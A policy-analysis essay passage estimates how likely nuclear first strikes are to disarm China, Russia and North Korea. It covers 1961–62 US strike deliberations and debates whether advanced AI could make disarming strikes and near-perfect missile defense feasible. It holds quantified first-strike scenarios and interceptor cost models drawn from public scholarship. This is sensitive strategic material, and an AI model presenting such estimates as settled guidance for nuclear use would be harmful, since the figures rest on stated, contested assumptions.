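Glaser and Fetter estimated that an attack on China's 20 silos had a 55 to 95 percent chance of destroying them all. China's noisy submarines had to sail for almost two weeks to bring the continental United States within range. That left 25 mobile launchers, which China kept in garrison with their warheads stored elsewhere. If American satellites could reliably find the launchers, 25 weapons might destroy them while they were parked, but 100 to 300 might be needed if they were moving along roads. Glaser and Fetter thought the launchers would probably survive if China sent them out with warheads early in a crisis, could fire them from unprepared sites and was careful to avoid detection.

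They concluded that the United States should give up trying to preserve its damage-limitation capability, mainly because the benefit was small. American and allied conventional forces, especially Japan's, should be able to keep China from winning a major war. They also thought that China could probably win the technical competition, and that pursuing damage limitation would strain relations and give both sides reasons to fire early in a crisis. China's conventional forces have grown a great deal since 2016, which makes the argument about conventional strength less certain today, but its larger nuclear force strengthens the technical argument.

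The next table applies the same success rates to the larger force. It uses Glaser and Fetter's range for the silos and an assumed 99 percent chance of destroying each mobile launcher.

| Force | Number in 2016 | Chance that none survives | Number now | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silos | 20 | 55–95% | 343 | 0–41% |
| Long-range mobile launchers | 25 | 78% | 132 | 27% |

Many of the new silos may be empty, so a surviving silo may not hold a missile. Still, to limit the number of arriving warheads to fewer than ten, the United States would have had to stop about four-fifths of China's long-range force in 2016. It would now have to stop about 98 percent of roughly 480 warheads.

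In *Living with Uncertainty* (2020), the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang modeled China's ability to retaliate after a Soviet attack in 1984 and after American attacks in 2000 and 2010. He found that Chinese retaliation was "far from assured" in every case. China had accepted this for decades, so Wu inferred that its leaders thought a small chance of retaliation was enough to deter. In *Certainty of Uncertainty* he calls this approach "first strike uncertainty," meaning that China tries to keep an attacker from being confident that a disarming strike would completely succeed. An attacker that wants to be 95 percent sure therefore has to make every layer work, while China only has to keep the attacker's confidence below that level.

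In a talk on the same model, Wu (2019) thought it highly unlikely that the United States could push China's deterrent below its 2010 level. China has since made that even less likely by expanding its arsenal. It had reached 620 warheads by January 2026, a number that the think tank CNAS (2022) had projected for 2030 in its low case. The buildup suggests that Beijing may no longer be content with the low standard Wu described, though it could have other motives.

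The result of an attack on China today would depend on its timing. A peacetime attack on garrisons and warhead storage sites might leave China with almost nothing to fire. But if one armed submarine with 12 missiles were at sea, the 44 American interceptors would have only about a 50 percent chance of stopping all 12, even if the missiles carried no decoys.

Suppose that in a crisis China has armed 160 silo missiles, sent all 132 mobile launchers onto the roads with one warhead each, and has one submarine at sea. If the attacker destroys 96 percent of the silos and 80 percent of the mobile launchers, and has an 80 percent chance of sinking the submarine, an average of about 35 warheads survive. The interceptors would stop about 22, leaving about 13 to arrive. If China's decoys worked, most of the 35 would arrive.

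### North Korea

For North Korea, the best-known public estimates each cover only some of the steps. Lieber and Press estimated how much of the road network sensors could watch, and the American Physical Society panel assessed the interceptors. A simple example can combine the two. Suppose that ten of North Korea's 60 or so warheads are on missiles that can reach the United States and the other 50 are on missiles that can reach only South Korea and Japan. Assume also that an attacker has a 90 percent chance of destroying each warhead before launch, that the United States can fire four interceptors at each surviving long-range warhead, and that regional defenses stop 80 percent of the shorter-range ones.

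| Share destroyed before launch | No warhead reaches the United States, without decoys | No warhead reaches the United States, if decoys defeat the interceptors | No warhead reaches South Korea or Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 96% | 35% | 36% |
| 99% | More than 99% | 90% | 90% |

North Korea is the only case in which an American president might reasonably hope that no warheads would reach the United States. South Korea and Japan are much more exposed because most of the arsenal can reach them. At 90 percent, an average of one warhead would hit one of the two countries.

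The example also assumes that the attacker knows about every base. If American intelligence had missed the undeclared base near China and nine missiles were launched, the 44 interceptors would have about an 83 percent chance of stopping all nine, again assuming no decoys.

In *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity* (2023), Lieber and Press, two of the strongest believers in counterforce, do not propose relying on disarming Russia or China. They suggest that the best way to deter nuclear attacks by regional adversaries is probably to threaten to disarm them in return. To deter a leading nuclear power from attacking American cities, they recommend threatening retaliation in kind.

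Ludvik notes that several great powers have considered disarming a smaller nuclear state, but none of these crises has ended in an attack on the smaller state's nuclear weapons. He attributes this mainly to conventional deterrence, but also to alliances, norms and geography. Seoul, for example, is within range of North Korean artillery.

### Which standard each case meets

The table compares the cases with the three standards: no warheads arrive, fewer than ten arrive, and fewer than a hundred arrive. The results come from the examples above, except for those from the 2006 model and Glaser and Fetter's study.

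| Case | Result | Strictest standard met on average | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, 2006 model, surprise in peacetime | No long-range launchers survive | None arrive, if every assumption holds | Russian warning and alert |
| Russia today, with one submarine and one mobile regiment hidden | 76 arrive | Fewer than a hundred, if Russia does not launch on warning | Submarines and mobile launchers |
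| China in 2016, before it disperses its launchers | Few or no warheads survive | Fewer than ten | How early China disperses armed launchers |
| China today, most warheads in storage | Few survive, or one submarine's 12 | Fewer than ten | Whether an armed submarine is at sea |
| China today, armed and dispersed | 13 arrive without decoys, up to 35 with them | Fewer than a hundred | Mobile launchers, then decoys |
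| North Korea, counting only the United States | Usually none arrive | Fewer than ten | Finding the launchers, then decoys |
| North Korea, counting allies | About one arrives | Fewer than ten | Finding the launchers |

Among the worked examples for today's forces, only the attack on North Korea gives a leader 95 percent confidence that no warhead will reach the United States, and only if North Korea has no working decoys.

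### Kaysen's plan for Berlin, 1961

American leaders had to decide whether to trust this kind of calculation in 1961 and 1962, when the United States had its greatest advantage over a nuclear rival. It could deliver several thousand nuclear weapons against the Soviet Union, which could deliver at most a few hundred in return.

In the summer of 1961, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was threatening to end Western access to West Berlin. Carl Kaysen, an economist on Bundy's staff, looked for an alternative to the existing war plan, which he estimated would kill 54 percent of the Soviet population if the United States launched its whole force. In a memo of September 5, which the National Security Archive has since published, he sketched a much smaller surprise attack. A few dozen bombers would fly low to avoid radar and strike 88 points at bomber bases and missile sites. Kaysen thought this would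 kill fewer than a million Soviet citizens, and probably not many more than 500,000.

The estimates of American deaths were much less certain. In *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983), the journalist Fred Kaplan reports that they ran from two or three million if the attack went well to 10 or 15 million if it didn't. Western Europe was in greater danger, because the plan targeted long-range forces and left many shorter-range weapons alone. Kaysen judged that the United States had "a fair probability of achieving a substantial measure of success." Kaplan also reports that Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's counsel, told Kaysen he was crazy.

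Kennedy took the idea seriously enough to question his commanders about it. On September 19 he asked whether an attack could surprise the Soviets, giving them no more than 15 minutes' warning, and how his commanders would plan a strike on Soviet long-range forces alone. Lieber and Press think Kennedy was asking whether he still had nuclear primacy. At a meeting the next day General Thomas Power, who commanded the Air Force's long-range bombers and missiles, warned that the Soviets might have many more missiles than American photographs showed.

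Power was wrong about the missiles. A day later, a new intelligence estimate put the number of Soviet intercontinental launchers at 10 to 25, down from 50 to 100 in June, and historians now think about four were working. But Kennedy had only the information available at the time, and his own commander was telling him that the target list might be badly incomplete. In October, Khrushchev dropped his deadline for a Berlin settlement, and Kennedy never had to decide whether to strike.

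### The warheads in Cuba, 1962

A year later, Kennedy considered a conventional air strike on the Soviet missiles in Cuba. The island was only 90 miles from Florida, and American aircraft could photograph it almost at will. Even so, on October 21 General Maxwell Taylor, by then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told him that the military could destroy at best 90 percent of the known missiles. According to McNamara's notes of the meeting, the known missiles were probably no more than 60 percent of the total. On those figures, the strike would have destroyed about 54 percent of the missiles, leaving about 17 of the 36 medium-range missiles with warheads that the Soviets had on the island.

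American intelligence knew much less about the warheads and never confirmed that any had arrived. According to a 2012 count by Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen, 158 were there. Nearly 100 of them were for short-range weapons meant to repel an invasion, including 80 for cruise missiles. Michael Dobbs's *One Minute to Midnight* (2008) describes how analysts had photographs of the bunker that held the warheads for the medium-range missiles but ruled it out because it was so lightly guarded. The CIA also thought there were about 10,000 Soviet troops in Cuba, when there were more than 40,000. Americans learned about the short-range warheads only in 1992, at a conference in Havana.

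Better sensors would not necessarily have identified the bunker, because the analysts already had the photograph and misjudged what it showed.

In September 1963, at a briefing on the nuclear balance, Kennedy asked whether American losses would be unacceptable even if the United States struck first. General Leon Johnson, who gave the briefing, said they would be. Lieber and Press date the end of the first era of American nuclear primacy to this briefing.

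### Whether a partial advantage is worth having

Matthew Kroenig, a political scientist at Georgetown University, argues that a state that would suffer less than its rival in a nuclear war can gain from that advantage, even if it cannot escape retaliation entirely. In a nuclear crisis neither side wants a war, but each can take steps that raise the chance of one, hoping the other will back down first. The side with less to lose can accept a greater risk.

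A simple rule shows how this works. A leader does better to stand firm as long as

chance of war × cost of war < value of what is at stake

Suppose a leader would accept 120,000 deaths to keep the disputed territory. If a war would kill 120 million of the country's people, the leader would accept up to a 0.1 percent risk of war. If damage limitation cut the toll to 30 million, that limit would rise to 0.4 percent. If only one warhead arrived and killed 500,000, it would rise to 24 percent.

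Jervis and Glaser would say that a leader facing 30 million deaths is about as cautious as one facing 120 million. Glaser and Fetter discuss a 1968 memo in which Defense Secretary Clark Clifford claimed that the Soviets would "lose their deterrent" if the United States could hold its losses to 10 to 40 million people instead of 120 million. They ask what an American leader would do at the risk of 10 to 40 million deaths but not at the risk of 120 million. Kroenig could reply that a crisis is a contest, and that being willing to run four times the risk could decide it. But a rival that cared four times as much about the territory would be willing to run the same risk. A rival quite likely would care that much, since crises often happen near the weaker side's home.

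The historical evidence is mixed. In a 2013 article in *International Organization*, Kroenig studied 20 crises between nuclear states and found that the side with more warheads achieved its main goals 54 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for the side with fewer. But the sample is small, and the stronger side often had other advantages. In the same issue, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found that threats by nuclear states were no more likely to force concessions than threats by other states.

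Lieber and Press argue that American nuclear superiority helped force Khrushchev to back down over Berlin and Cuba. They also say that, by Soviet accounts, he sent the missiles to Cuba partly to escape that superiority. But in 1982 six of Kennedy's senior advisers, including McNamara and Bundy, wrote in *Time* that nuclear superiority had not been a critical factor. The United States also had overwhelming conventional forces around Cuba, and it secretly promised to remove its own missiles from Turkey. Lantis adds that overwhelming nuclear superiority did little to help the United States stop Iran and North Korea from pursuing nuclear programs. Lieber and Press reply that superiority should matter most when American stakes are high.

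Brendan Green, a political scientist at the University of Cincinnati, argues in *The Revolution That Failed* (2020) that American leaders in the 1970s did not think mutual assured destruction was secure, and that they used the arms competition to put political pressure on Moscow. In earlier work with Austin Long, he found that Soviet leaders doubted their own ability to retaliate, even with thousands of warheads. An advantage too small to win a war may therefore still worry a rival. A worried rival can make concessions, but it can also adopt launch on warning or build a system like Perimeter.

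## Judging the claim that advanced AI would change the result

Writers who expect advanced AI to end nuclear deterrence usually combine three claims, and each needs its own evidence. AI could extract more information from sensor data, which would help an attacker find mobile launchers and submarines. It could make satellites and interceptors far cheaper, which would let the attacker afford much larger defenses. It could also speed up research so much that a rival would have no time to adapt.

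### Pimpale's argument

Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, has made the most detailed public case for this claim. He sets his scenario between 2032 and 2038, when either the United States or China has much better AI than the other. He thinks no other country could attempt a disarming strike. The AI writes most software, does most routine office work and works around the clock, while people run the experiments. It doesn't have to be superintelligent.

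In his June 2026 article, Pimpale argues that deterrence has lasted more because of the cost of defenses than because of physical limits. If AI took over most of the design, integration and paperwork, an interceptor might cost $100,000 instead of $10 million while the rival's missile still cost $1 million, which would reverse the cost-exchange ratio in the defender's favor.

Pimpale proposes defending the attacker's homeland with hundreds of ground-based interceptors, each carrying tens of kill vehicles. He expects AI to cut their price from $70 million each, a 2011 figure, to about $3 million. Lasers would help tell warheads from decoys, and about 100,000 more interceptors would be stationed in orbit. He estimates that the orbital layer would cost roughly $20 billion, assuming that each interceptor weighs a tonne and costs $100,000 to build and another $100,000 to launch.

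He estimates that a state could develop a disarming capability two to five years after gaining a sufficient AI lead. Its defense would only have to stop a few dozen missiles that the first strike had missed. He thinks stopping an intact arsenal would probably still be implausible.

### The case that deterrence would survive

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, disputed this claim in a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* essay and in an interview with 80,000 Hours. They argue that an attacker has to solve many hard problems at once, and that AI does little for some of them. AI might help locate a command bunker 700 meters underground, but a nuclear weapon dropped directly on top would probably not destroy it. Many countermeasures are also simple. A rival can drive its launchers faster or build decoys without matching the attacker's AI.

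The attacker also can't rehearse. Lalwani imagines telling the president that an AI system knows with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons are, and asks whether the president would believe it.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani make an exception for a very fast takeoff, in which AI goes from below human ability to far above it within weeks or months. Lalwani says this "could really change the calculus." Even then, they expect armed forces to take much longer to test and adopt a technology than a laboratory takes to invent it. Their disagreement with Pimpale is therefore narrower than it seems, because all three think the result depends on whether the attacker can build faster than the rival can adapt.

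Leopold Aschenbrenner, a writer on AI, claims that superintelligent systems could find an enemy's nuclear weapons and disable them with billions of tiny drones. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, are unsure whether he is right. They point out that the first nuclear weapons contained no computers and that nuclear weapons are not on a network, so nobody can hack them directly. They accept that the systems that carry launch orders might be easier to attack.

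They also describe what a desperate rival might do, such as rigging its arsenal to fire automatically. It could also threaten to cause a nuclear winter by detonating a hidden stockpile on its own territory, which no missile defense could prevent. That threat is weak, because explosions in a remote place would burn too little to produce much soot. Pimpale considers a similar threat using bombs built to spread long-lasting fallout. He thinks most of it would land near the explosions, but the rest could still kill tens of thousands to millions of people in the attacker's country. He thinks this would be a good deterrent if enough of the bombs went off, although the attacker could strike them first and prepare its population.

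In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) list a "transparent ocean," the ability to pinpoint mobile launchers and a complete missile defense among the weapons AI might make possible. They don't estimate how well any of these would work, so the list is weak evidence that any is feasible. Their argument about timing is more useful. They expect rivals to sabotage a threatening AI project before it produces such weapons, a situation they call mutual assured AI malfunction. Rivals could therefore start responding years before the first interceptor reached orbit.

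The same list includes a "fog of war machine," meaning AI that generates elaborate deceptions. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* notes that Edward Geist, a RAND scholar, uses the idea to argue that deterrence could hold. Geist's reading fits a disarming strike better, because the attacker has to locate every weapon, while the rival only has to keep a few hidden.

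### How much of the hardware's cost AI could remove

If AI removes 90 percent of a product's cost, the price falls to a tenth. The price can't fall below the cost of the work that AI cannot do, so the share of intellectual labor in the cost limits how far the price can fall.

To estimate that share, Pimpale uses the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and administration takes 21 to 22 percent. The remaining 31 to 51 percent goes to building and launching rockets. If AI did all the research and administration at no cost, total spending would fall by a factor of two to three. A tenfold cut would also require removing 68 to 80 percent of the cost of building and launching, which includes welding, assembly and materials.

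Pimpale replies that the parts a company buys contain engineering labor too. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, although its physical components may cost only a few thousand. The rest is mostly research and testing, spread over few units. This is a good reason to expect large savings from AI. But a factory that made 100,000 star trackers would spread those costs even without AI, so a rival with large factories could have much of the same saving. Pimpale himself suspects that, without AI, a company like SpaceX could build the homeland interceptor for about a quarter of its present cost.

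His price for an orbital interceptor starts from a 1988 estimate for Brilliant Pebbles, which is $0.9 million to $1.5 million in today's money. AI would have to cut that by about 90 percent to reach $100,000, or cut CBO's average of $22 million per satellite by 99.5 percent. The next table shows what his 100,000 interceptors would cost under different assumptions, with a fifth of them replaced every year.

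| Assumption | Price of each interceptor | Launch price per kilogram | Initial cost | Yearly replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pimpale's prices | $100,000 | $100 | $20 billion | $4 billion |
| Pimpale's interceptor, with the launch price CBO expects | $100,000 | $500 | $60 billion | $12 billion |
| The low price Lair and colleagues assumed, with the same launch price | $1.3 million | $500 | $180 billion | $36 billion |
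| CBO's average, including launch | $22 million | Included | $2.2 trillion | $440 billion |

The United States spends more than $800 billion a year on defense, so it could afford the first three. Even if Pimpale's estimate is ten times too low, a superpower could still pay for the constellation. But if CBO's estimate is close, the constellation would be unaffordable.

The cost-exchange ratio is harder to reverse, because most orbital interceptors are too far away to reach a missile when it launches. At Pimpale's prices and CBO's ratio of 780 satellites per missile, countering one more missile in the same area would cost $156 million, nearly four times Moric's estimate of $42 million for the missile. But if the first strike destroyed 95 percent of the missiles on the ground, the attacker would have to plan to intercept only one in 20, and the cost per added missile would fall to about $8 million.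 Cheap interceptors could therefore reverse the ratio only for an attacker that could already find nearly all the missiles.

The 100,000 interceptors might also be able to engage more missiles than Pimpale assumes. He allows 10,000 interceptors for each missile launched from one place, so his constellation could engage a salvo of ten. At CBO's ratio, it could engage about 128, enough to cover the missiles from several submarines.

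### Factories, launches and trials

Building 100,000 interceptors would mean making 137 a day for two years or 55 a day for five. The slower rate is about 20,000 a year, 50 times the number of THAAD interceptors that the United States plans to make each year. The constellation would weigh 100,000 tonnes, so a rocket that carried 100 tonnes would have to fly 1,000 times, once every 18 hours for two years or every 44 hours for five.

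Starlink's 10,500 satellites show that one company can make and launch thousands of spacecraft, so these rates aren't absurd. Pimpale agrees that production is the largest technical uncertainty in missile defense, because running a factory well depends heavily on knowledge that workers have never written down. He also notes that the silo for each homeland interceptor costs about $21 million, mostly for manual labor and materials, which AI would do little to reduce. His forecast doesn't assume any progress in robotics, so capable robots would strengthen his case a great deal.

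Trials limit the speed of development in a similar way. Suppose a weapon takes ten years to develop: six for design and analysis, and four for building and testing prototypes. If AI did the design and analysis ten times as fast, the program would still take 4.6 years. Even if that work took no time, the program would take four. Pimpale calls such a program "experiment-limited." To keep to his shortest estimate, the attacker would have to shorten the trials as well.

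### How much AI speeds up research in late 2026

AI is improving quickly at software, the work Pimpale's argument needs first. His essay describes systems that complete hour-long tasks 80 percent of the time. The research group METR reported in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of at least 16 hours half the time. Anthropic, which makes Claude, said in a September 2026 post that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make that rating.

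OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern" for well-defined tasks lasting a few days and aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If it succeeds, the AI in Pimpale's scenario could exist years before 2032.

AI has increased the amount of work done much more than the finished output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues had AI agents work on questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. None of this evidence concerns rockets or sensors. It supports forecasting much faster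 design, but not yet much faster weapons programs.

### Whether the rival would have time to adapt

Pimpale puts the American lead over China in AI at about seven months. Building the system would take two to five years, so if the lead stayed at seven months, China would have equally good AI at least 17 months before the United States finished. China could then cut the cost of its own missiles, decoys and anti-satellite weapons. It also has more industrial capacity than the United States.

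Pimpale expects the lead to grow, because better AI speeds up the development of the next AI. A lead of a few months could then matter as much as a lead of several years does today. He also expects governments to stop the leaks that now spread new methods between laboratories. Both are plausible, but AI methods have so far spread fast, and rivals can copy a model by training their own on its answers. He thinks sabotage could delay the leader by several more months. His argument is stronger for Russia, which has no significant AI industry and might depend on openly available models several years behind the best.

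Even a rival with poor AI can raise its alert level within days. The attacker would have to finish its preparations before the rival noticed them, so secrecy matters as much as speed.

The peacetime surprise attack that Pimpale considers most feasible works only if the rival suspects nothing. But he also says that missile defense makes the plan viable, and that a large buildup of orbital interceptors would be extremely visible. An attacker might claim that its interceptors were meant only to stop North Korean missiles, but Russia and China already reject similar assurances about Golden Dome. Pimpale accepts that missile defense fits a public buildup better than a secret one, and an attacker that builds up publicly loses the peacetime surprise.

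Better intelligence analysis would be much easier to hide. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that if the United States used AI to learn more from data it already collects, other states might not know about the breakthrough. This is the most worrying version of the sensor claim, because a rival can't respond to a threat it hasn't noticed. But better analysis can only use what existing sensors record. An attacker might secretly become very good at finding launchers in the open, but reliably tracking quiet submarines would probably take new sensors in the water or in orbit, and a rival would see many of them.

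### Whether simulation can replace a test

Simulation works best where engineers already know the physics. AI could simulate millions of interceptor designs, choose the most promising and reduce the number of test flights needed to perfect one. Mass-producing interceptors would also make real tests cheaper, so an attacker might be able to afford 59 of them. If none failed, the tests would show with 95 percent confidence that a layer stops at least 95 percent of warheads.

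But these tests and simulations would include the rival's decoys, wartime submarine patrol areas and backup communications only as the attacker imagined them. If the attacker guessed wrong, running more simulations with the same guess would not reveal the error. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that Geist thinks some of these problems may be impossible to compute even for extremely advanced AI. Winter-Levy isn't sure he would go that far, but the argument against relying on simulation doesn't depend on Geist being right.

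AI could make an unpleasant surprise less likely by searching for the attacker's own mistaken assumptions, inventing countermeasures and testing the system against them. But the attacker's leader would have no reliable way to measure how much the risk had fallen.

### The 1,000-warhead case with better inputs

The earlier example of an attack on 1,000 warheads can show how much these gains might matter. Suppose AI raises the share of silo warheads the attacker destroys from 95 to 99 percent, and the share of mobile warheads from 80 to 95 percent. The chance of sinking each of the four submarines also rises from 80 to 95 percent. The first layer of missile defense now stops 90 percent of the warheads that reach it, up from 50 percent, and the second stops 95 percent, up from 80 percent. No state has shown that it could achieve these rates against a capable rival.

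| Force | Warheads | Survive the first strike, original case | Survive the first strike, improved case | Arrive, original case | Arrive, improved case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silos | 600 | 30 | 6 | 3 | 0.03 |
| Mobile launchers | 200 | 40 | 10 | 4 | 0.05 |
| Submarines | 200 | 40 | 10 | 4 | 0.05 |
| Total | 1,000 | 110 | 26 | 11 | 0.13 |

The average number of warheads that arrive falls from 11 to 0.13, and the chance that none arrives rises from about one in 2,800 to 88 percent. This large improvement still leaves a 12 percent chance of losing at least one city, which is too high for a leader who wants to be 95 percent sure that no warhead will arrive.

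The next table changes one assumption at a time in the improved case.

| Change to the improved case | Average number that arrive | Chance that none arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | 88% |
| A 5 percent chance that one fault disables both defenses | 1.4 | 84% |
| A 10 percent chance that the rival launches its silo missiles on warning | 0.43 | 80% |
| The attacker destroys only 80 percent of the mobile warheads | 0.28 | 76% |
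| Decoys cut the first defensive layer from 90 to 50 percent | 0.65 | 58% |

The shared fault raises the average number of warheads that arrive more than tenfold. If it occurs, all 26 or so surviving warheads arrive, or more than 60 if a submarine has also escaped. The chance that nothing arrives would stay below 95 percent however good the interceptors became. Only better evidence about the fault could raise that limit. The launch-on-warning result is generous to the attacker because it assumes the defenses would work as well against more than 600 warheads as against 26.

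### What a believer and a sceptic should conclude

A reader persuaded by Pimpale should conclude that AI could make damage limitation much better but not near-perfect. The improved case would save most of the people who would have died in the original one, and a leader already convinced that war was coming might take an 88 percent chance. Anyone claiming more has to explain how the attacker would rule out a shared fault, why the rival wouldn't raise its alert level during a visible buildup, and why the attacker's AI lead would last longer than the construction. These conditions are easiest to meet against a small nuclear state with no advanced AI industry, and hardest to meet between the United States and China.

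Today's prices and test records are weak grounds for scepticism, because both could change within a decade. Nothing in physics rules out 100,000 cheap interceptors, and AI that designs them may arrive sooner than Pimpale expects. Better arguments are that nobody can test for some faults and that some countermeasures take only days. Both arguments could fail if AI improves so quickly that a state can find most of its rival's weapons before the rival suspects anything.

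Even if the capability never works, sceptics also have reason to worry about it. Shanahan warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that AI able to locate submarines reliably could erode a state's confidence that it can retaliate, and a state might lose that confidence because it is mistaken about its rival's AI. Kimball (2026) writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the United States, China and Russia are already seeking to upgrade their arsenals, partly by deploying more long-range weapons. An attacker that began building the capability in the 2030s would therefore probably face more weapons than the 2026 figures show.
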